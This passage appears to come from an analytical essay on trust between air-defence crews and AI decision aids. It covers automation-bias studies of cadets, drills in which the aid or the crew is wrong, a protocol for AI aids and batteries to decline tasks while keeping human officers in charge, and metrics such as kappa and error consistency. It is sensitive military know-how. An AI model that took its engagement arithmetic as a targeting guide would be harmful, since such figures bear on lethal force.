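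In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Those percentages are of all such rounds, including the ones in which the AI was right. Using a statistical model limited to rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

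The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had been tested extensively and 4.6% when it had not, while the public changed between 11% and 12% in both cases. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to either group. Displaying an aid's test record for the type of threat a trained crew is facing could therefore help the crew decide how much to trust it.

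The figures for distrust are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that people discount correct advice far more often than they accept wrong advice. But the number of rounds analysed suggests that many of these people already agreed with the AI. The 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis covers 516, and should have covered far fewer if it were limited to rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet. A cadet who was right at first and then received correct advice had no reason to switch, but would apparently count as having rejected it. The 44.4% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how often an officer would refuse correct advice that conflicts with their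 own view.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is more convincing, but it may not come from their training. The cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% correct in practice, while the public got 52%, which is close to guessing. The cadets also volunteered for a small course credit and took part three years later, when AI was far more familiar. The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but the researchers didn't assign anyone to training at random and don't claim to have proved that training caused it.

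The picture quiz also differs greatly from an engagement, because the cadets worked alone and nobody's life depended on their answers. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the software hasn't alerted them. Kahn and colleagues cite Vincennes as a case in which the crew rejected Aegis's correct identification of an airliner, but Aegis couldn't identify aircraft types and had only displayed the aircraft's altitude correctly.

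Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. Crews may therefore need to check better aids more deliberately, because their rare mistakes are harder to catch. They also cite Horowitz and Kahn (2024), who ran the same aircraft task with 9,000 adults and found that the pattern across levels of AI experience resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overestimate what they know. A one-hour introduction to the aid could leave a crew more confident but no better at judging its advice.

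### What crews should rehearse

Ordinary practice won't give crews enough experience of disagreeing with the aid. If an aid is wrong once in 100 recommendations, a crew that completes 50 practice engagements has about a 60% chance of never seeing it make a mistake. Instructors therefore have to create disagreements deliberately.

Drills should include cases where the aid is wrong and cases where the crew is wrong. If the aid is wrong in 36 of 40 drills, a crew that always rejects its advice will score 90% and learn that rejecting advice is how to pass. With 20 drills of each kind, always rejecting and always accepting both score 50%. Instructors should tell crews that they chose these cases for practice, and should also run ordinary sessions with a realistic number of errors. Otherwise, crews may conclude that the aid is wrong half the time.

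| Situation | What the instructor sets up | What the crew practises |
|---|---|---|
| The aid is wrong | The aid labels a returning jet as a missile | Objecting at once, then checking the flight schedule |
| The crew is wrong | A voice report describes a climbing aircraft as descending | Checking the altitude and giving up their own plan |
| Both are wrong | The crew and the aid share a map with an old civil air corridor | Checking an outside source even though the plans agree |
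| The aid is silent | A drone approaches in a gap in the aid's sensor coverage | Acting without waiting for an alert |
| The plan changes | A new recommendation appears at second 120 | Checking only the change and keeping to the deadline |
| Nobody answers | The second officer's line is dead | Applying the fallback rule without further calls |

The drill in which the crew is wrong needs the most care, because an officer has to abandon a plan in front of subordinates. Instructors can make that easier by giving as much credit for dropping a bad plan as for catching a bad recommendation. They should also let junior crew members practise objecting to a senior officer who has sided with the aid.

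Afterwards, the crew needs to know why the two plans differed, as well as which was better. If the crew learns only that the aid was right about the missile, they may trust the aid too much next time. If they learn that it was right because it had a newer track, they can check the age of the track the next time the plans differ.

Directive 3000.09 already requires some of this. The services must certify that operators have been trained in a weapon's capabilities, doctrine and drills, and must review that training periodically so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions. An instructor could reasonably argue that a crew who have never seen their aid make a mistake don't meet that standard.

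### When two levels of command disagree

The cases so far have put the crew and the aid in the same place, but Cruz and colleagues also considered conflicts between aids. They warned that an AI might choose the wrong action when another AI disagrees, and that a threat might then hit a friendly target. In their area-defence scenario, the higher-level aid calls for action against the bombers, but the local aid targets the cruise missiles.

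Both aids could be following their own CONOPS perfectly. Suppose the local battery has four long-range interceptors and can aim them using another unit's radar track. Four cruise missiles are heading for the airfield. The two bombers that launched them carry six more missiles each, intended for other bases. An interceptor has a 0.8 chance of stopping a missile and a 0.5 chance of stopping a bomber, and every missile that gets through hits its target.

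The local CONOPS is meant to protect the airfield. Firing one interceptor at each missile prevents 3.2 hits on average, while shooting at the bombers prevents none, because their missiles are already in the air. The higher-level CONOPS is meant to limit hits across the region. Firing two interceptors at each bomber gives a 75% chance of destroying it, which prevents 9 of the 12 later hits on average. Each aid therefore recommended the better plan for its purpose, and both would pass a conformance test.

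Giving both aids the same edition wouldn't help unless that edition ranked the two purposes. Even then, the aids could disagree about how many missiles the bombers have left. If each bomber has three or more, attacking the bombers prevents more hits across the region than defending the airfield does. If each has two, attacking them prevents 3.0 hits, and defending the airfield is slightly better. The local sensors can't detect the bombers, so headquarters should send the missile count with the task.

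The most dangerous outcome is a refusal that headquarters doesn't know about. If the local aid shoots at the cruise missiles while headquarters assumes it is shooting at the bombers, headquarters won't send anyone else, and all 12 remaining missiles may hit other bases. If headquarters learns of the refusal in time to send fighters with a 50% chance of stopping each bomber, the expected number of later hits falls to six. A refusal reported in time can therefore save several bases even if nobody changes their mind about the airfield.

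### How to refuse a task without dropping it

A non-concurrence protocol, a formal way to disagree with a task, has to work in seconds. It should start with a standard message that both people and software can read, such as this invented one: "Battery 3 declines task 41, bombers. Four missiles will hit the airfield in 80 seconds. Engaging missiles instead. Bombers uncovered. CONOPS edition 12. Reply within 15 seconds."

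The reason given in that message lets headquarters correct a mistake, such as an old track. The alternative lets it adjust the wider plan, and the word "uncovered" shows that somebody else must take the bombers. The edition number quickly reveals an outdated CONOPS. The message should also distinguish "cannot" from "advise against", because a battery with no interceptors left can't change its answer, while one that merely prefers another target can.

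Headquarters must acknowledge the refusal, and its aid should immediately mark the bombers as unassigned. If the acknowledgement doesn't arrive, the local unit should repeat the message by another route while continuing with the fallback plan. That plan should depend on time. For instance, the local unit might deal first with anything due to hit its site within 90 seconds, and otherwise carry out headquarters' task until someone changes it.

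The two aids should exchange only one refusal and one reply before they pass the dispute to people. Otherwise they could trade counterproposals indefinitely, and the crews would have to restart their checks with each new plan. One officer at headquarters should have the authority to decide, with a deputy in case that officer is out of contact.

It also matters whether the task comes from an officer or only from software. The White House memorandum defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals", so an aid can't be part of it. A local crew that declines a higher-level aid's recommendation isn't disobeying anyone unless an officer has made the recommendation an order. Each task should therefore list the officer who approved it, or the rule under which an officer delegated the decision.

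If that officer overrules the refusal, the crew should carry out the order unless it is unlawful or the rules of engagement forbid it. Leaving the airfield undefended may be the right decision for the region, but the protocol should make the officer who overrules the local unit responsible for warning the people at the airfield while they can still take shelter.

Allied crews also need a way to refuse a task without giving a reason, because their nation may restrict its forces in ways it can't fully explain to its partners, or may be relying on intelligence it can't share. The message needs a code for "national restriction". When headquarters receives that code, it should give the task to someone else, because arguing would take time and could not change the restriction.

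Planners can find many of these refusals before a fight by sending each ally the same 30 invented tasks and asking which ones its forces would decline and how long approval would take for the rest. Suppose one ally lets its aid fire at missiles when nobody answers, and another requires an officer to approve every launch, which takes 40 seconds. Headquarters could then assign the second ally's batteries to threats it will detect early, and keep the first ally's for missiles that appear with little warning.

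## Measuring whether the shared document helps

After a headquarters gives its crews and their AI aids the same CONOPS, it will want to know whether engagements improve. The easiest figure to collect is the agreement rate, which requires only a log of what the crew and the aid each chose. But the rate rises when both start making the same mistake as well as when both improve.

### One hundred cases

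Suppose a crew and an aid face the same 100 cases, each with two options, such as firing and holding fire. The crew chooses correctly in 80 cases and the aid in 90.

If their errors are independent, the crew is equally likely to be wrong whether the aid is right or wrong. Both are then right in 72 cases (80% of 90) and both wrong in 2 (20% of 10). Because there are only two options, the crew and the aid choose the same one when both are wrong, so they agree in 74 cases.

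Now suppose that both follow the same flawed document. The aid still gets 10 cases wrong, and the crew gets the same 10 wrong, plus 10 of its own. They agree in 90 cases, including the 10 that both get wrong. Neither has become more accurate, but five times as many errors now pass without a disagreement to reveal them.

A good document would make both the crew and the aid more accurate. Suppose it raises the crew to 90 correct decisions out of 100 and the aid to 95. If their remaining errors are independent, they agree in 86 cases out of 100 and are wrong together in one case out of 200.

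| Out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Flawed shared document | Good shared document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew right | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Aid right | 90 | 90 | 95 |
| Agreement | 74 | 90 | 86 |
| Wrong together | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Chance of being wrong when they agree | 2.7% | 11.1% | 0.6% |

A headquarters that compared the two documents by agreement rate would pick the flawed one.

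Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects the agreement rate for chance. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement chance would produce. If the crew and the aid each choose each option half the time, *p*ₑ is 0.5, so 74% agreement gives a kappa of 0.48 and 90% gives 0.80. Kappa is also higher with the flawed document, because the formula doesn't take into account which choices were right.

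Kappa is still useful when one option is much more common than the other. Suppose the crew and the aid each hold fire in 90 of 100 cases. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree in 82 cases on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 82% agreement would give a kappa of zero. A unit that reports 82% agreement on a quiet patrol may therefore have no evidence that its aid and crew agree more often than chance.

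### Counting shared errors

The shared-error rate is the share of cases in which the crew and the aid choose the same wrong option. With more than two options, they can also choose different wrong ones. If there are five options and independent errors fall evenly on the four wrong ones, only a quarter of the cases in which both are wrong will be shared errors. In the rest, the crew has a disagreement to investigate.

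To count shared errors, analysts need a standard for which decisions were correct, and it can't be the CONOPS. If it were, a crew and an aid that both followed a flawed document would score 100%. The standard has to come from the purpose of the engagement, measured for example by how much of the base survives. A single outcome isn't enough to judge a decision, because an interceptor with a 70% chance of a kill will miss three times in ten even when firing it was the right choice. Analysts can instead rerun the simulation from the moment of decision, many times with each option, and count the option that does better on average as correct.

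The shared-error rate also falls when either side simply becomes more accurate, so analysts should compare it with the rate expected if the two sides' errors were independent. With two options, that is the product of their error rates. For the flawed document, the expected number of shared errors is 2, but there are 10. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) expresses this comparison as a single number called error consistency. It has the same form as kappa, but it counts how often both sides are right or both are wrong, and calculates the expected figure from their accuracies. In the 100 cases, error consistency is 0 with independent errors, 0.62 with the flawed document and 0 with the good one. It is the only single-number measure here that distinguishes overlapping mistakes from better decisions.

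A good document could also cause some errors to overlap. If the crew's 10 remaining errors included all 5 of the aid's, the crew and the aid would be wrong together in 5 cases, up from 2, even though both had become more accurate. Headquarters should therefore publish shared errors alongside accuracy.

Shared errors are also rare, so measuring their rate precisely takes many cases. If a crew and an aid share 2 errors in 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 0.2% to 7%. With 40 shared errors in 2,000 cases, it narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%.

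### Why some disagreement is worth keeping

During an engagement, nobody can check decisions against the correct answers, and a disagreement may be the crew's only sign that something is wrong. The crew disagrees with the aid in 8 of the 10 cases the aid gets wrong when their errors are independent, but in none of them when they share the flawed document.

The crew can use those disagreements to do better than either side alone. If it settles 85% of them correctly, the independent pair gets 94 of the 100 cases right, compared with 90 for the aid by itself. With the flawed document, even perfect discussion can't raise the score above the aid's own 90.

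Researchers call it complementarity when people and AI do better together than either does alone. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) statistically combined people's and neural networks' answers to a difficult image-recognition task. Mixed combinations could beat combinations of only people or only networks, even when one side was less accurate. The size of the accuracy gap at which this still held depended on how closely the two sides' confidence was correlated. A crew somewhat less accurate than its aid can therefore still improve the result, provided it makes different errors.

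Independence is more valuable against an enemy. The 100-case calculation assumes that cases arrive at random, but an opponent who learns which 10 cases the aid gets wrong will try to create more like them. An independent crew is still right in 8 out of 10 such cases, while a crew that shares the aid's errors is always wrong.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, make a related argument about whole armed forces. They warn of "algorithmic monoculture", in which common AI architectures reduce the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise novelty, deception and surprise. They also argue that officers develop judgement by exercising it, so a force that habitually defers to software will eventually have fewer people able to notice when the software is wrong. Their remedies include exercises where officers practise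 contesting AI advice, and written records of commanders' reasoning.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes were becoming more similar as the models became more capable. This gives some support to the worry about monoculture, and it means a second aid may be a poor substitute for an independent crew.

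Brittain-Hale and Soldaat are less convincing on how often people defer to automation. They write that people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations are demonstrably wrong. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice only about 8% of the time, so the figure evidently depends heavily on the people and the task. Their article is about strategic command, where a general may have days to reflect. A battery crew with 100 seconds has much less time to form the intuitive grasp of a whole situation that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want to protect.

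The largest review of the evidence, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), is discouraging about whether teams realise the potential gain. It pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

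The 100-case example suggests why. The independent pair disagrees in 26 cases, and the aid is right in 18 of them. A crew that always deferred to the aid would settle 69% of these disagreements correctly, so a crew that sometimes overrules it has to beat that figure to do better than the aid alone. Independence is most valuable for decisions where the crew has an advantage over the aid, which might include judging whether a silent aircraft is an airliner. When predicting where a ballistic missile will land, the crew will probably be wrong in most disagreements.

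The crew and the aid can still assess the facts separately when they share a CONOPS, so they remain more independent than these arguments might suggest. But a mistake in a shared rule, such as the wrong value for the port, would affect both. Someone who uses neither the document nor the aid, such as a planner from another unit, should therefore check the priorities.

### The price of an argument

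Discussing a disagreement takes time, and in a short engagement, leaving it unresolved can do more harm than a shared error. The earlier figure of 94 correct cases is based on the assumption that the crew always finished its discussion before the last useful moment to fire.

Suppose instead that the crew settles half of all disagreements late, and that a late decision is as bad as a wrong one. The crew still settles 85% of the other half correctly.

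| Good decisions in time, out of 100 cases | Independent errors | Flawed shared document | Good shared document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disagreement runs late | 94 | 89 | 97 |
| Half run late, with no fallback | 83 | 84 | 91 |
| Half reach the deadline, and the crew then follows the aid | 92 | 89 | 96 |

When half of the disagreements run late, the flawed document does slightly better than having no document. It causes more shared errors, but it leaves the crew and the aid with 10 disagreements to settle instead of 26. The two options do equally well when about 41% of disagreements run late. A crew that often runs out of time could therefore be better off with a seriously flawed document than with none.

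A fallback rule reverses that result. If the crew follows the aid whenever discussion reaches the deadline, and there is still time to launch, the independent pair scores 92 and the pair with the flawed document scores 89. A commander who fears long arguments should set a fallback rule before accepting a document that nobody has checked. The good document does best in every row, which is a reason to work on a document's quality rather than on agreement for its own sake.

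The argument from time is stronger for ballistic missiles than for unidentified aircraft, for which holding fire is usually the safe default.

Agreeing quickly doesn't help a crew and an aid if they agree to fire at the wrong aircraft. Military writers arguing for faster planning still quote General George Patton's preference for "a good plan violently executed now" over a perfect one next week, but both of the plans he compared were at least good.

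### What CADET and RAID measured

For decades, researchers have compared military planners with and without software. Two of the older American programmes used useful methods, although neither tested a shared document.

*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) contains the quotation from Patton and describes a decision aid called the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET). An officer gives CADET a rough plan for a large Army unit, with up to about 20 main tasks, and the software expands it into as many as 500 detailed actions with timings, routes and expected losses.

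To test it, Kott and colleagues took five brigade attacks from past exercises and collected the detailed plans that human staffs had written by hand. CADET produced its own plan for each attack, and a retired officer corrected 2% to 3% of the entries. The researchers then prepared every plan in two styles, one that looked computer-generated and one that looked handwritten. This meant standardizing the terms and correcting the spelling in the human plans, and adding spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to CADET's. They assigned the resulting 20 packages at random to nine judges, nearly all of them serving or recently retired senior officers. Each judge graded four packages from different scenarios without knowing whether a human staff or CADET had produced them.

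On a scale of 1 to 10, CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4. A plan took about 0.4 person-hours with CADET and about 16 without it. Kott and colleagues call this almost two orders of magnitude faster, although it is a factor of only about 40. People familiar with similar exercises estimated the 16 hours, because nobody had timed the original staffs.

The trial was too small to establish that the plans were equally good. Nine judges graded four packages each, and the 36 grades had a standard deviation of about 2, so the true difference could be a full grade in either direction. The judges also disagreed sharply about the same plan.

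Disguising the plans was a good precaution. The human plans averaged 3.9 in their original style and 4.4 across both styles, so the tidied versions must have averaged about 5. Chance could explain the difference, but rewriting the plans in a neater style may have affected their grades more than replacing the staff with software did. Anyone comparing a crew's plan with an aid's should first put both in the same format.

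CADET's users also had trouble understanding its output, even though it came in a standard Army planning table. Kott and colleagues suggest that such a table works well as shorthand for one's own reasoning but badly for understanding someone else's. The same could be true of a CONOPS. Officers who helped write a priority list may understand it much better than a crew that only receives the finished list, so a trial should use crews who did not help draft the CONOPS.

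In a second test, two teams of eight officers went through a full planning cycle, one by hand and the other with several aids, including CADET. The team with the aids finished much faster, and its plans were of similar quality. Because only one team used each method, the test cannot separate the effect of the software from the effect of the people.

The other programme came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and added a live opponent. Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, tested software called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making), which predicted an enemy's next moves in a simulated city and recommended responses. A commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people. The order varied. The five people playing the enemy didn't know whether the commander had RAID or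 the staff, and they said in interviews afterwards that they couldn't tell.

RAID's side scored higher in 11 of 18 pairs. If the software and the staff were equally good, RAID's side would do at least that well by chance about 24% of the time. In the second of the two experiments, RAID averaged 75.5 and the staff 72.3 over nine pairs. Ownby and Kott report that difference as significant at only the 81% level, below the 95% that researchers usually require. Given the spread in the scores, a trial would need about 77 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

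Some of the narrower results were clearer. On average, the staff's predictions of where enemy teams would go were about twice as far off as RAID's, and RAID identified demoralised or unenthusiastic enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. RAID spotted only slightly more feints, four of the nine against the staff's three.

RAID's design ruled out studying disagreement, because Ownby and Kott required commanders to follow the software's general recommendations so that the scores would reflect the software. Both sides could also see the position and strength of every unit, which removed differences in information, and the game stopped every 15 minutes for a new set of predictions. These choices were sensible for testing predictions, but an air-defence crew gets no pauses and has to decide whether to follow the aid. The DASH experiments didn't measure agreement either.

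### A trial of the remedy

A trial of a shared CONOPS has to vary separately whether the crew and the aid have the same document and whether that document is good, which takes only four conditions.

| Crew's document | Aid's policies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Sound | The remedy works as intended |
| Sound | Flawed | They conflict, and the crew has the better rule |
| Flawed | Sound | They conflict, and the aid has the better rule |
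| Flawed | Flawed | They agree on a bad rule |

Comparing the first condition with the two mismatched ones measures how much the remedy helps. Comparing the last condition with the mismatched ones tests the argument from time, because crews in the last condition quickly follow a bad rule while crews in the mismatched conditions have to argue.

Four conditions can be ordered in 24 ways, so 24 crews could each take all four in a different order. As in the RAID games, each crew would be compared with itself, which removes much of the effect of differences in skill between crews. The organisers would need four fictional regions, each with its own document and flaw, so that a crew that spots one flaw doesn't know what to look for next. They should also rotate the regions among the conditions and give crews equal practice with every document. Otherwise, a difference between conditions might come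 from an easier region or extra training.

Each session could have 25 engagements. The flaw would change the right choice in five of them, for example by reversing the values of the port and the airfield. Another five would contain planted errors unrelated to the document, such as an old radar track, a friendly jet labelled as a missile, or a false voice report of a descent. The other 15 would be ordinary. The whole trial would give 600 engagements in each condition, including 120 with planted errors.

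The planted errors would show whether a shared document makes crews check the aid less. If crews with matching documents catch fewer of these errors than crews with different documents, part of the remedy's benefit comes from reduced checking.

For every engagement, the software should record the crew's private first choice, the aid's recommendation, the final decision, the time of each, and the outcome. Analysts should calculate the agreement rate and shared errors from the first choices, because the final decisions include cases in which the crew deferred to the aid and would overstate agreement. A late order should count as a failure even if the plan was good.

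Crews should see the version number on the aid's screen in ordinary service, but the organisers should hide it during the trial because it would reveal the mismatched conditions. The officers who mark the decisions shouldn't know the condition either. A live enemy team would make the trial more realistic but engagements hard to compare, so the organisers should save it for a smaller second round in which the enemy team has read the CONOPS and tries to exploit it.

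Before the trial, the organisers should write down what result would count as success. Suppose sound, matching documents produce four more good outcomes per 100 engagements than mismatched ones, mostly by saving time, but crews using them catch only 30% of planted errors instead of 60%. The trial contains far more errors than crews would meet in service, so the analysts have to adjust for that. If the real aid makes such errors in 5 of every 100 engagements, weaker checking reduces good outcomes by 1.5, and the document is clearly worth having. If it makes them in more than about 13, the document does more harm than good until crews learn to check the aid again.
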